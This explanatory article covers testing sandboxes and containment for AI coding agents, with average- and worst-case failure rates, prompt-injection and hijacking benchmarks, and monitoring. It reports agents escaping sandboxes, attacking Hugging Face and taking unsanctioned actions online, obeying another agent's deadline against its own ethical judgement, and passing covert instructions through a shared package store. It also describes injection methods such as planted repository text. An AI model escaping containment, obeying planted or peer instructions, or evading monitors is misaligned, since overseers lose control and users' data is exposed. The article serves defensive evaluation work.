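# Testing the Containment of AI Agents: Typical Behaviour and Worst Cases

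## What containment is and the two ways to test it

AI coding agents are language models that work on software by using tools to read and edit files, run commands and call online services, often for many steps with nobody watching. Containment is the set of limits, enforced from outside the model, on what an agent can reach or change. Without containment, an agent runs commands with the same permissions as the person using it, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

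Developers can test a containment boundary by measuring how often it fails while agents do ordinary work, or by looking for the conditions under which it fails most. A boundary that easily passes one of these tests can still fail the other badly.

### A repair task and the limits around it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a date-handling test fails in a web application and fix the problem. The agent has to read the source code and the test, change a few lines, and run the test suite. It may also need to download a software library from a public registry. It doesn't need the developer's email, passwords stored elsewhere on the disk, or a connection to an arbitrary website, but on an unconfined machine it can reach all of them. Developers' machines are valuable targets because of the credentials they hold, and NVIDIA mentions cloud credentials, access tokens and keys to other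 servers.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has fairly tight defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard local mode in which Codex can read files, and can make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking. Network access is off, and Codex must ask before it edits a file outside the folder or runs a command that needs the network.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and networks available to the code run in it) with different limits. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, shell commands can write only to the working directory and contact only approved domains, but by default they can read almost the whole computer. An agent fixing the date test could therefore open a private key it didn't need, and the network limit would have to keep the key from being sent out. Anthropic pairs the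 file and network limits because, without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files, and without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

A boundary can be enforced at several levels. An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, restricts a process and every program that process starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists version-control tools, package managers and test runners as examples of programs that inherit the restriction. Inheritance matters because coding agents write programs and then run them. According to NVIDIA, a control built into the agent application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor what a program launched by that command does. Coverage still has to be checked for each product. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, confines shell commands but not the agent's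 own file-editing tools, which run under separate permission rules.

A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code inside the container can therefore directly exploit a flaw in the kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available. A network allowlist lets the agent contact only the listed domains. A permission check is a human or automated decision on whether a proposed action may run.

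Real deployments combine these measures. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own staff use Codex inside a sandbox. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An automated reviewer can approve low-risk requests to act outside the sandbox.

No stack removes the access that the job requires. An agent that can write to the project can damage it, and one with any outbound connection can leak whatever it can read, according to Anthropic's guide. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Containment shrinks the blast radius but can't eliminate it without making the agent useless.

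### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, instruct them to stay inside the project, and run classifiers over what the models read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes these measures from containment, which limits what an agent is able to do by restricting its environment. According to the article, the other measures shape only what an agent "tends to do", because models are probabilistic.

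*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it constrains its actions. It adds that an attacker who has completely fooled a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action whatever the model intended.

Permission checks don't fit neatly into this division. They count as containment because they operate outside the model and can block its actions. But they rely on the judgement of a person, who may be tired, or of another model, which may be wrong. An operating system rule against writing outside a folder involves no judgement, though it can have bugs or an administrator can misconfigure it. An evaluator therefore has to look for different faults in permission checks than in operating system rules.

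### Who or what might get through

Anthropic sorts the risks to an agent by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker. Users can direct an agent to do harm on purpose, or carelessly by telling it to run a destructive command they do not understand. Models can take harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its own models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Models can also overstep without bad intent. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

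Outside attackers can attack the software around an agent in conventional ways, or they can use a newer method called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. The term dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This can happen because the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word), and nothing inside the model enforces a line between instructions and data.

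Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the remote form of this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion tools. The attacker only needs access to something the application will retrieve. For a coding agent, that could be a code repository, a proposed change from a stranger, a configuration file or the reply from an online tool. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the main user types in, and describes adversarial inputs that hijack an agent into performing the attacker's actions. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, and advises designers to constrain what the system can do with fixed, non-AI safeguards.

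The three origins make little difference to a boundary. A careless user, a model pursuing its own goal and a planted instruction can all lead to the same command, and a sandbox that contains no password cannot leak one in any of these cases. Evaluators can therefore test with a misbehaving model, meaning one that itself works against the boundary, without settling why it does so.

Testers need a threat model, which is a statement of who the adversary is, what it can do, what it wants and what is out of scope. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these assumptions into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict a claim of security or any experiment could. For the date-handling job, the threat model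 might be that the adversary can alter one file in the repository, knows how the sandbox works and wants a copy of the developer's private key, with theft of the laptop out of scope. Granting the adversary this knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold even when its design is public.

According to Rashidi, the rules of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 included a threat model of this kind. Contestants attacking Claude Code, Codex or the coding tool Cursor had to start from something they controlled, such as a web page or repository, and cross a security boundary during common use of the agent. Only getting the model to produce bad output did not qualify, nor did attacks that needed the permission system switched off. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products.

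### Two definitions

Average-case evaluation measures how often a boundary fails over a stated range of ordinary tasks and behaviour. Write $D$ for the distribution of tasks and $p(x)$ for the probability that the boundary fails while the agent works on task $x$. It is a probability because the same agent can act differently on two runs of one task. The average-case failure rate is the expected value

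$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,].$$

Worst-case evaluation measures whether a boundary fails against the strongest adversary within a stated set of abilities and resources. Let $S_B$ be the set of strategies open to an adversary with budget $B$, and let $p(x,s)$ be the probability of failure on task $x$ when the adversary uses strategy $s$. The worst-case failure rate is the highest that any of those strategies achieves:

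$$R_{\text{worst}}(B) = \max_{s \in S_B}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x,s)\,].$$

Both definitions depend on what counts as a failure. An agent that deletes half the project's tests has done bad work inside its boundary, so an evaluator who scores that as an escape is not measuring containment.

Research on image classifiers, the source of much of this vocabulary, puts the maximum inside the expectation (Carlini and colleagues; Robey, Chamon and colleagues, *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022). The adversary picks the most damaging small change to each picture, and the evaluator averages the resulting losses. This is equivalent to putting the maximum outside the expectation if a strategy may be a rule that selects a different attack for each task. Robey and colleagues also define a measure between the average and the worst case, which ignores a small, chosen fraction of the possible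 changes and requires good performance on the rest. Whether a containment tester can safely ignore any fraction of the possible attacks depends on whether somebody will search for them.

An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. A company keeps a password file beside its code. It installs a permission check that blocks any command the agent proposes if it appears on a list of commands that would open the file. Over 10,000 ordinary repair tasks, the agent opens the file ten times, always because a test program happened to load it, so the estimated average-case rate is 0.1%. The company then tries three strategies for planting instructions in the repository, each on 200 tasks.

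| Planted instruction | File opened | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file with the usual command | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Open it with a less common command | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Have a program open it, which the check does not look inside | 130 of 200 | 65% |

Among these three strategies the worst-case rate is 65%. Pooling the rows would give 22%, which is the success rate of an attacker who picks one method at random and sticks with it. Mixing attacks into the ordinary tasks would hide the problem almost entirely. If one task in 10,000 carried the third instruction, the average-case rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.106%. Yet the ten accidents and the 130 successes come from the same security hole, which an operating-system rule would close by making the file unreadable to every program the agent starts. The company would then have to find the next most successful strategy.

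### The adversary's budget

The worst-case formula needs $B$ to limit the adversary. An adversary with no limits could rewrite the sandbox software or bribe the administrator, so the maximum would be 100% for every boundary. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, which nobody can defend against an attacker who is free to alter the model itself. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the limits an evaluator should state: the adversary's knowledge of the model, number of queries, computing power and time.

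These choices greatly affect the result. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round attacks on agents, reports the attack success rate as the share of 945 attack runs that reached the goal. The share was 0.32% after one round, 3.70% after three, 8.99% after ten and 11.43% after fifteen. The researchers scored the same recorded runs at earlier cut-offs, so the figures show how success built up in those runs. An attacker that knew it had only three rounds might have used them differently.

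Anthropic reports a similar pair of numbers for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan: roughly 0.1% success on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the particular defence. Evaluators have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts they care about, because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 9.5% for $p = 0.001$ and $k = 100$. The reported figure is lower, perhaps only because 0.1% is rounded, or perhaps because attacks in some scenarios fail however many times the attacker tries.

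A larger budget adds strategies to $S_B$ and removes none, so the true worst-case rate cannot fall as $B$ grows. A worst-case figure is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its budget.

### What a finite test can establish

Sampling works well for the average case. An evaluator who draws 1,000 tasks at random from $D$ and sees no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the average-case rate is below about 0.3%. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand samples often suffice for such an estimate, and that no similar procedure exists for the worst case. The strategies in $S_B$ are not a population with a typical member. An evaluator tries some subset $T$ of them, and

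$$\max_{s \in T}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x,s)\,] \;\le\; \max_{s \in S_B}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x,s)\,].$$

Apart from sampling error, the true worst case is at least as bad as the measured one. A successful attack proves that the boundary can fail, but even after a hundred unsuccessful attacks, the next one might work. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, states the general rule that observation can show a thing to be insecure, "but not the reverse".

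A clean result is therefore more reassuring the harder the testers tried to break containment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can query the defended system and refine the attack. A fixed set of old attacks is a particularly weak choice of $T$ because those attacks were tuned to other defences.

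Instead of testing the model to find which outputs an attacker could obtain, a tester can reason about the checks around it. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a framework for protecting private data that agents handle, assumes that the adversary fully controls the language model's outputs but has no control over the fixed checks on its inputs and outputs. A proof that the checks hold for every possible output would remove the need to search for the outputs an attacker could obtain. The proof would still depend on the assumption that the adversary cannot control the checks. Herley observes that all formal security proofs start from premises about what an attacker can and cannot do, and do not cover an attacker who violates those premises.

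Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that evaluators include such conditions in the result, naming the scenarios they ran, the attacker positions they assumed and the uncertainty that remains. After its repair, the invented company could accurately report that none of three planted instructions, each tried on 200 tasks without revision, got this version of the system to open the password file.

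## Why a security boundary is judged by its worst case

Testing a boundary on a random sample of a thousand tasks gives a decent estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use, but no number of attacks can establish how badly it might fail. Security engineers still care more about the worst case. Their argument has four premises, some more important than others.

### Attackers choose the input

The average-case failure rate weights each situation by how often it comes up, so the planted instruction that got the agent to open the password file 65% of the time would barely have changed the invented company's average. This weighting makes sense for accidents, because nobody arranges them. But an attacker who knows about a flaw will put the file that triggers it in a repository the agent is going to read, however rare such files are in ordinary work.

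Attackers can look for such flaws by installing the same coding agent on their own machines and trying things until something works. Sometimes they can also read the boundary's source code. For example, Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders could audit it, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

The premise applies only to inputs that an attacker can influence. If an agent reads only files that the company's own staff wrote, an outsider has little influence over what it reads. But most coding agents also download libraries and read other people's documentation.

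### Small rates and many sessions

A company with 500 developers who each start 20 agent sessions a day, 250 days a year, would run 2.5 million sessions a year. If the boundary fails once in 100,000 sessions, the company should expect 25 failures a year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a working week of 50,000 sessions is 39%.

To have a 95% chance of getting through the year without a failure, the company needs a failure rate of about one in 49 million sessions. It could not establish that rate by watching ordinary work, because it would have to see nearly 150 million sessions in a row without a failure, or almost sixty years of its own traffic, to claim it with 95% confidence. Carlini and colleagues make this point about machine learning in general, noting that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.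 Someone looking for the fault may find it much sooner.

This arithmetic alone justifies requiring a very low average failure rate, but not worst-case testing. Worst-case testing is needed because failures under attack are not independent. For example, one planted instruction in a popular library can reach thousands of sessions on the same day.

Adding a second check can also help less than expected, because both checks may miss the same actions. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence will let some harmful actions through. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful actions, only 0.01% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 1% do when their mistakes are the same. An attacker who can search for actions that both checks miss may succeed more than 1% of the time, because the 1% is an average over actions that weren't chosen to evade the checks.

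### Tendencies change

A measured failure rate describes one model with one set of instructions and permissions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running with its misuse classifiers switched off, took the other two. A company that had tested its boundary with only one model would therefore know little about what would happen if it switched to another.

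According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes and are less likely to misread a situation, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Developers also give models more access over time. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

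Behaviour can even shift during a single task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of a model's intent made at the start of a test, although new risks can arise during a long task. Alabi would reassess the model, its tools and the task after each change.

An operating-system rule stays the same when a company replaces the model, which is the main reason to judge the rule separately from the model's habits. But worst-case results also go out of date, because a new model may find a bug in the sandbox that its predecessor missed. A stronger model increases the adversary's budget $B$ in the worst-case formula, so the testers have to attack the boundary again with that model.

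### A boundary that stops a hostile model stops a careless one

An adversary can always choose to do nothing. Call that strategy $s_0$. The agent then behaves as it ordinarily would, so $p(x,s_0)=p(x)$, and because the worst-case rate is a maximum over all the available strategies,

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x,s_0)\,] \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}}(B).$$

A low worst-case rate therefore guarantees a low average-case rate on the same tasks. The reverse is false, as the company with the password file found when its rate rose from 0.1% to 65%.

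The programmer Simon Willison (2026) applies the same reasoning to design. Some agent products let a command run without approval if it matches a list of safe patterns. Willison distrusts such lists, and wrote about them after a security firm used a command on one agent's list to make the agent run malicious code. He would rather assume that an agent's commands can do anything the operating system lets the process do, and put a fixed sandbox around the agent.

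The guarantee covers only the failures that the tester counts. If the imagined adversary wants to steal a private key, a clean result doesn't show whether an agent could wipe a production database by mistake. A confused agent might do many things that a thief would have no reason to try. For the worst case to cover accidents, the tester has to include destruction among the adversary's goals.

### From Satan's computer to AI alignment

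The best-known image of this idea comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. The worst case for a protocol is an opponent who controls the network and can alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham attributed the errors to this opponent, who in effect makes the programmer work on a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

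Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Satan's computer", where an attacker causes the faults, with "Murphy's computer", where a program has to survive random errors and mistakes. An engineer who has made each of two random faults rare can usually expect them to seldom occur together, but an attacker will cause both at once if the attack requires it. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help with Murphy's, an early version of the claim that defences against malice also cover carelessness.

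Carlini and colleagues (2019) applied the same thinking to machine learning, where the worst case is the most damaging input an adversary can produce within stated limits. They had real attackers in mind, but they also recommended testing against an adversary where no attacker exists, as a way to find rare faults. If a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance.

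In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the possible adversary is the system itself. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons for assuming the worst case and complained that people conflate them. One reason is that something is optimising against you, as a chess opponent does. Another is that most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nobody is choosing among them. Some safety research assumes that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards.

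Shlegeris's distinction is useful for containment. Prompt injection plainly involves somebody optimising against the defender. This is less obvious when nobody has hijacked the model and it has no hostile goal. But an agent that works hard at a task also searches for ways around whatever blocks it, and it can find the same hole that a malicious agent would. It can therefore be reasonable for testers to assume an adversary even if they think the model isn't malicious.

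### Objections

The true worst case cannot be measured, so the reported figure depends partly on the skill of the red team (the group that attacks a system to test it). Two red teams may report very different figures for the same sandbox, and a vendor could get a flattering figure by hiring the weaker one. Stating the budget helps, but a team's skill is hard to express as part of a budget.

A successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, but developers can also find an upper bound. Following Willison's assumption, they can list everything the agent's processes may read, change or contact, and treat all of it as lost. If the operating system enforces these limits correctly, the damage can't extend beyond the list. For the agent repairing the date-handling test, the list might contain the project folder and one package registry. The developer then knows, without running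 any attacks, that the private key is safe unless the sandbox has a flaw, and the red team can spend its time looking for one.

Strict boundaries also make agents less useful. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic says limits both the damage the agent can cause and the work it can do. Claude has no lasting workspace there and cannot reach the user's files. Anthropic also argues that as agents take on work that used to need a whole team, not deploying them means giving up a lot.

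Worst-case testing shows what each extra permission exposes, so that a developer can decide whether the work it allows is worth the risk. The developer doesn't have to choose the tightest boundary. Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great, while expecting to release models of similar ability more broadly once defenders had hardened critical systems. A tight boundary can also save work, since an agent inside it can run without someone approving each action. But worst-case results are insufficient by themselves, because a sandbox that blocked everything would withstand every attack. Developers also need to test a sample of ordinary tasks to find out how often a boundary interferes with legitimate work.

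A related worry is that security teams are preparing for the wrong problem. Most agents will never face a skilled attacker, but all of them make mistakes, and the agents that the AI Security Institute caught were acting on their own. If everyday accidents cause most of the harm, perhaps developers should study those.

A harmless accident can become an attack without any change in the agent. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports on researchers who scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies, looking for files that websites publish for language models to read. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, these files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. An agent that followed such a pointer would ordinarily find nothing. The researchers then registered a handful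 of the names and supplied packages that would contact their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The researchers traced installs to coding agents including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Before the registration, an average-case test would have recorded a few failed downloads and no harm, but afterwards the same behaviour ran a stranger's code inside a company. Accident records are still valuable because they show which gaps agents find by accident. They are also the only guide to damage inside the boundary, such as an agent deleting work it was allowed to edit, which backups protect against better than any sandbox.

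The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community treats rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes an endless list of risks will follow from them. They would instead identify particular risks and build defences against each, and they name cyberattacks by autonomous agents as one urgent case. Applied to containment, their objection is that assuming an adversary who can do anything makes every hole look equally fatal, so a security team can't tell which to fix first.

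That is a good argument against assuming an unlimited adversary, but it applies much less to a threat model that limits the attacker's resources. Suppose testers find that any stranger who proposes a change to a repository can make the agent leak a test database, and that someone with an undiscovered kernel flaw could take over the whole machine. Losing the machine is worse, but the team should probably fix the leak first, because so many more people could cause it. The team can learn from the tests what resources each attack requires and how much damage it does. Testing the boundary can't determine whether anyone will commit those resources, so the team has to make a judgement about people.

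### Green on whether sandboxing is enough

All of this assumes that a good enough boundary would solve most of the problem. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University, examined that assumption in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), after agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

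Willison describes two camps. Information security specialists hold that alignment isn't the issue, because people already know how to build sandboxes that work and the labs should build them. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, said in July that a freely downloadable model from 2025 with suitable tooling could have done the same, and that only people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes should be surprised. The alignment camp replies that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, so developers must make sure that agents don't want to get out. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) similarly reports researchers' warnings that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

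Green sides with the security specialists on the labs' record. He writes that OpenAI's chief information security officer runs a team that handles product security, while the escapes all happened on the research side. In August the company was still writing rules on who could stop a training or evaluation run. He concludes that because the labs have not done containment properly, nobody can really tell whether the models or the infrastructure were at fault. This limits what either camp can conclude from the incidents, which show that some weak boundaries failed but not how a well-built one would have performed.

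Green disagrees with the specialists about what good sandboxes could achieve. Agents are useful because they have access to information, much of which arrives over networks that carry traffic both ways. Sealing an agent off completely would make it less capable and, during an evaluation, would also make the test obvious to it. Green compares a sandbox to a prison with unbreachable walls and a front gate that stands open all day to visitors and parcels. The walls are worth having because they force all the traffic through the gate, but somebody still has to inspect that traffic.

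The boundary also keeps changing. Green quotes an anonymous member of OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of researchers building and altering training environments, adding tools and changing dependencies. Any of these changes can break an assumption that an environment's security depended on, so a worst-case test run last month may be weak evidence about the security of the current configuration.

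No human could read everything that agents send and receive, so Green expects the labs to use other models as guards. These "wardens" would probably be cheaper and less capable than the agents they watch. He argues that this brings the alignment problem back, because anyone who doubts that trustworthy models are possible has no reason to trust the warden. He offers some evidence, which he tells readers to treat with caution. Analysts at the testing organisation METR used a model to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and noticed that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

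Green slightly overstates a real difficulty. A warden has a narrower job than an agent, needs no tools of its own, and can be wrong only about the traffic that reaches it. Testers can attack it thousands of times before anyone relies on it. Fixed rules can also reduce what it has to judge, for example by keeping passwords out of the sandbox. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, but they are cautiously optimistic. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

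In his last argument, Green departs from both camps and suspects that the more pressing danger is agents' obedience to other agents. One OpenAI agent judged an attack on Hugging Face to be clearly unethical, then reversed itself when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents in separate sandboxes also found that they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and these instructions changed what the recipients did. If the store were replaced with email or shared documents, Green writes, a worm would have everything it needs: a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the message on.

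Green expects this to happen even to carefully designed products. His example is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which runs in a container, keeps credentials away from the model, and has a separate component outside the sandbox that decides whether each action may go ahead. Green admires the design, but the component has to work out which requests are legitimate, and he compares that task to the long, losing fight against spam and viruses. He fears that large numbers of agents will stay inside their sandboxes while carrying out orders from someone with no authority to give them. A worst-case test that counted only escapes would pass all of these agents. To catch them, testers have to measure what an attacker can do through the channels the boundary leaves open.

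## Agent hijacking tests in which the attacker can retry and adapt

An indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through a channel that the boundary leaves open on purpose, such as an inbox or a web page, so the attacker may not need to break the sandbox. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this "agent hijacking". In January 2025, under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it published an experiment on how much the measured success rate depends on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that new attacks written for one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a separate test, repeating attacks 25 times raised the rate from 57% to 80%.

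A hijacking test directly measures the model, not the containment around it. But people who build containment can use the result to estimate how often it will have to hold against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

### The AgentDojo test environment

CAISI ran its experiment in AgentDojo, an open-source environment built by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (*AgentDojo*, 2024) filled these settings with dummy data and gave the agent 74 tools for reading and changing it.

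Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attacker goals like sending money to the attacker's account. The attack text goes into places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting produced 629 test cases.

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
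|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An ordinary program checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts and files after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

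Agent hijacking tests also record whether the agent completes the user's task, since an agent that did nothing would otherwise look safe. A low attack success rate can reflect incompetence too, because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. The models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack.

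AgentDojo came with a few ready-made attacks, but its designers argue that evaluators should write new ones for each new defence, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Even choosing the best of four existing wordings for each test case raised the success rate by about another 10%. Researchers have kept extending the environment, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations of user task and injection task.

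### New attacks on the same model

CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so its scores are out of date. At the time, it was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11% of the time.

CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and scored them on other Workspace tasks that it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, so its success can't be explained by quirks of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much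 about the system an agent is running in.

Both measurements used the same model, and only the set of attacks changed. The 11% was already the maximum across the existing attacks. A developer who reported it would have been accurate, but readers would have learned almost nothing about how often an attacker willing to write new attacks would succeed. The 81% is only a lower bound on that rate.

CAISI also added attack goals that AgentDojo had lacked, including stealing all of a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails en masse. For another goal, it gave the agent a command line in a container that stood in for the user's computer, and the attack tried to make the agent download and run an untrusted program. Attacks frequently succeeded for all of these goals. The command-line test is the closest to a coding agent's situation. Once the untrusted program is running, it can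 do things the model would have refused to do, and the damage depends on what the sandbox lets it reach.

An average success rate can obscure differences in how often attacks succeed and how much harm they would do. CAISI found an average success rate of 57% across five injection tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and would have serious consequences. The file theft succeeded much less often, but one success would do far more harm than any number of innocuous emails. Success rates varied just as widely in the original AgentDojo results. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, while one travel task, which required the agent to do two unrelated harmful things, never succeeded.

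### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Because an agent can act differently on each run, CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on the five injection tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $kp$ is small, this is roughly $kp$, so doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the attacker's chance.

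With $p=0.57$ and $k=25$, the formula gives a chance of complete failure below one in a billion, but CAISI's attacks still failed about 20% of the time. The formula is probably this far off because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On easy tasks the attack succeeds almost at once, so later attempts add nothing, and they also add nothing on tasks where the agent never follows the planted instruction.

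This holds generally. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success on one attempt in scenario $i$, let there be $n$ scenarios, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$. If attempts within each scenario are independent, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The inequality holds because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises (an instance of Jensen's inequality). For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally difficult. Putting an average single-attempt rate into the formula therefore overstates the success of an attacker who only retries.

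Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark show a gap in this direction. The single-attempt success rate was about 0.1%, from which the formula predicts about 9.5% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 5–6%. The system card (the report on a model's testing that its developer publishes with it) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives more detail. The benchmark had 19 scenarios, and the 100-attempt rate for Opus 4.7 was 6.0% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, and 4.8% without.

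Differences in difficulty between scenarios could easily produce these numbers. If 18 of the 19 scenarios were impossible for the attacker and attempts in the remaining one succeeded 1.9% of the time, the average single-attempt success rate would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in the vulnerable scenario and no chance in the others, for an average of 4.5%. If two scenarios were vulnerable, each with a 0.95% success rate per attempt, the average after 100 attempts would be 6.5%.

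Rounding might explain the gap equally well. A published figure of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15% before rounding, and for that range the formula predicts 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.7 are too small to distinguish the two explanations, but results from models that attackers hijacked more often can distinguish them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Gray Swan's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the Opus 4.8 card includes a coding test with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

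| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
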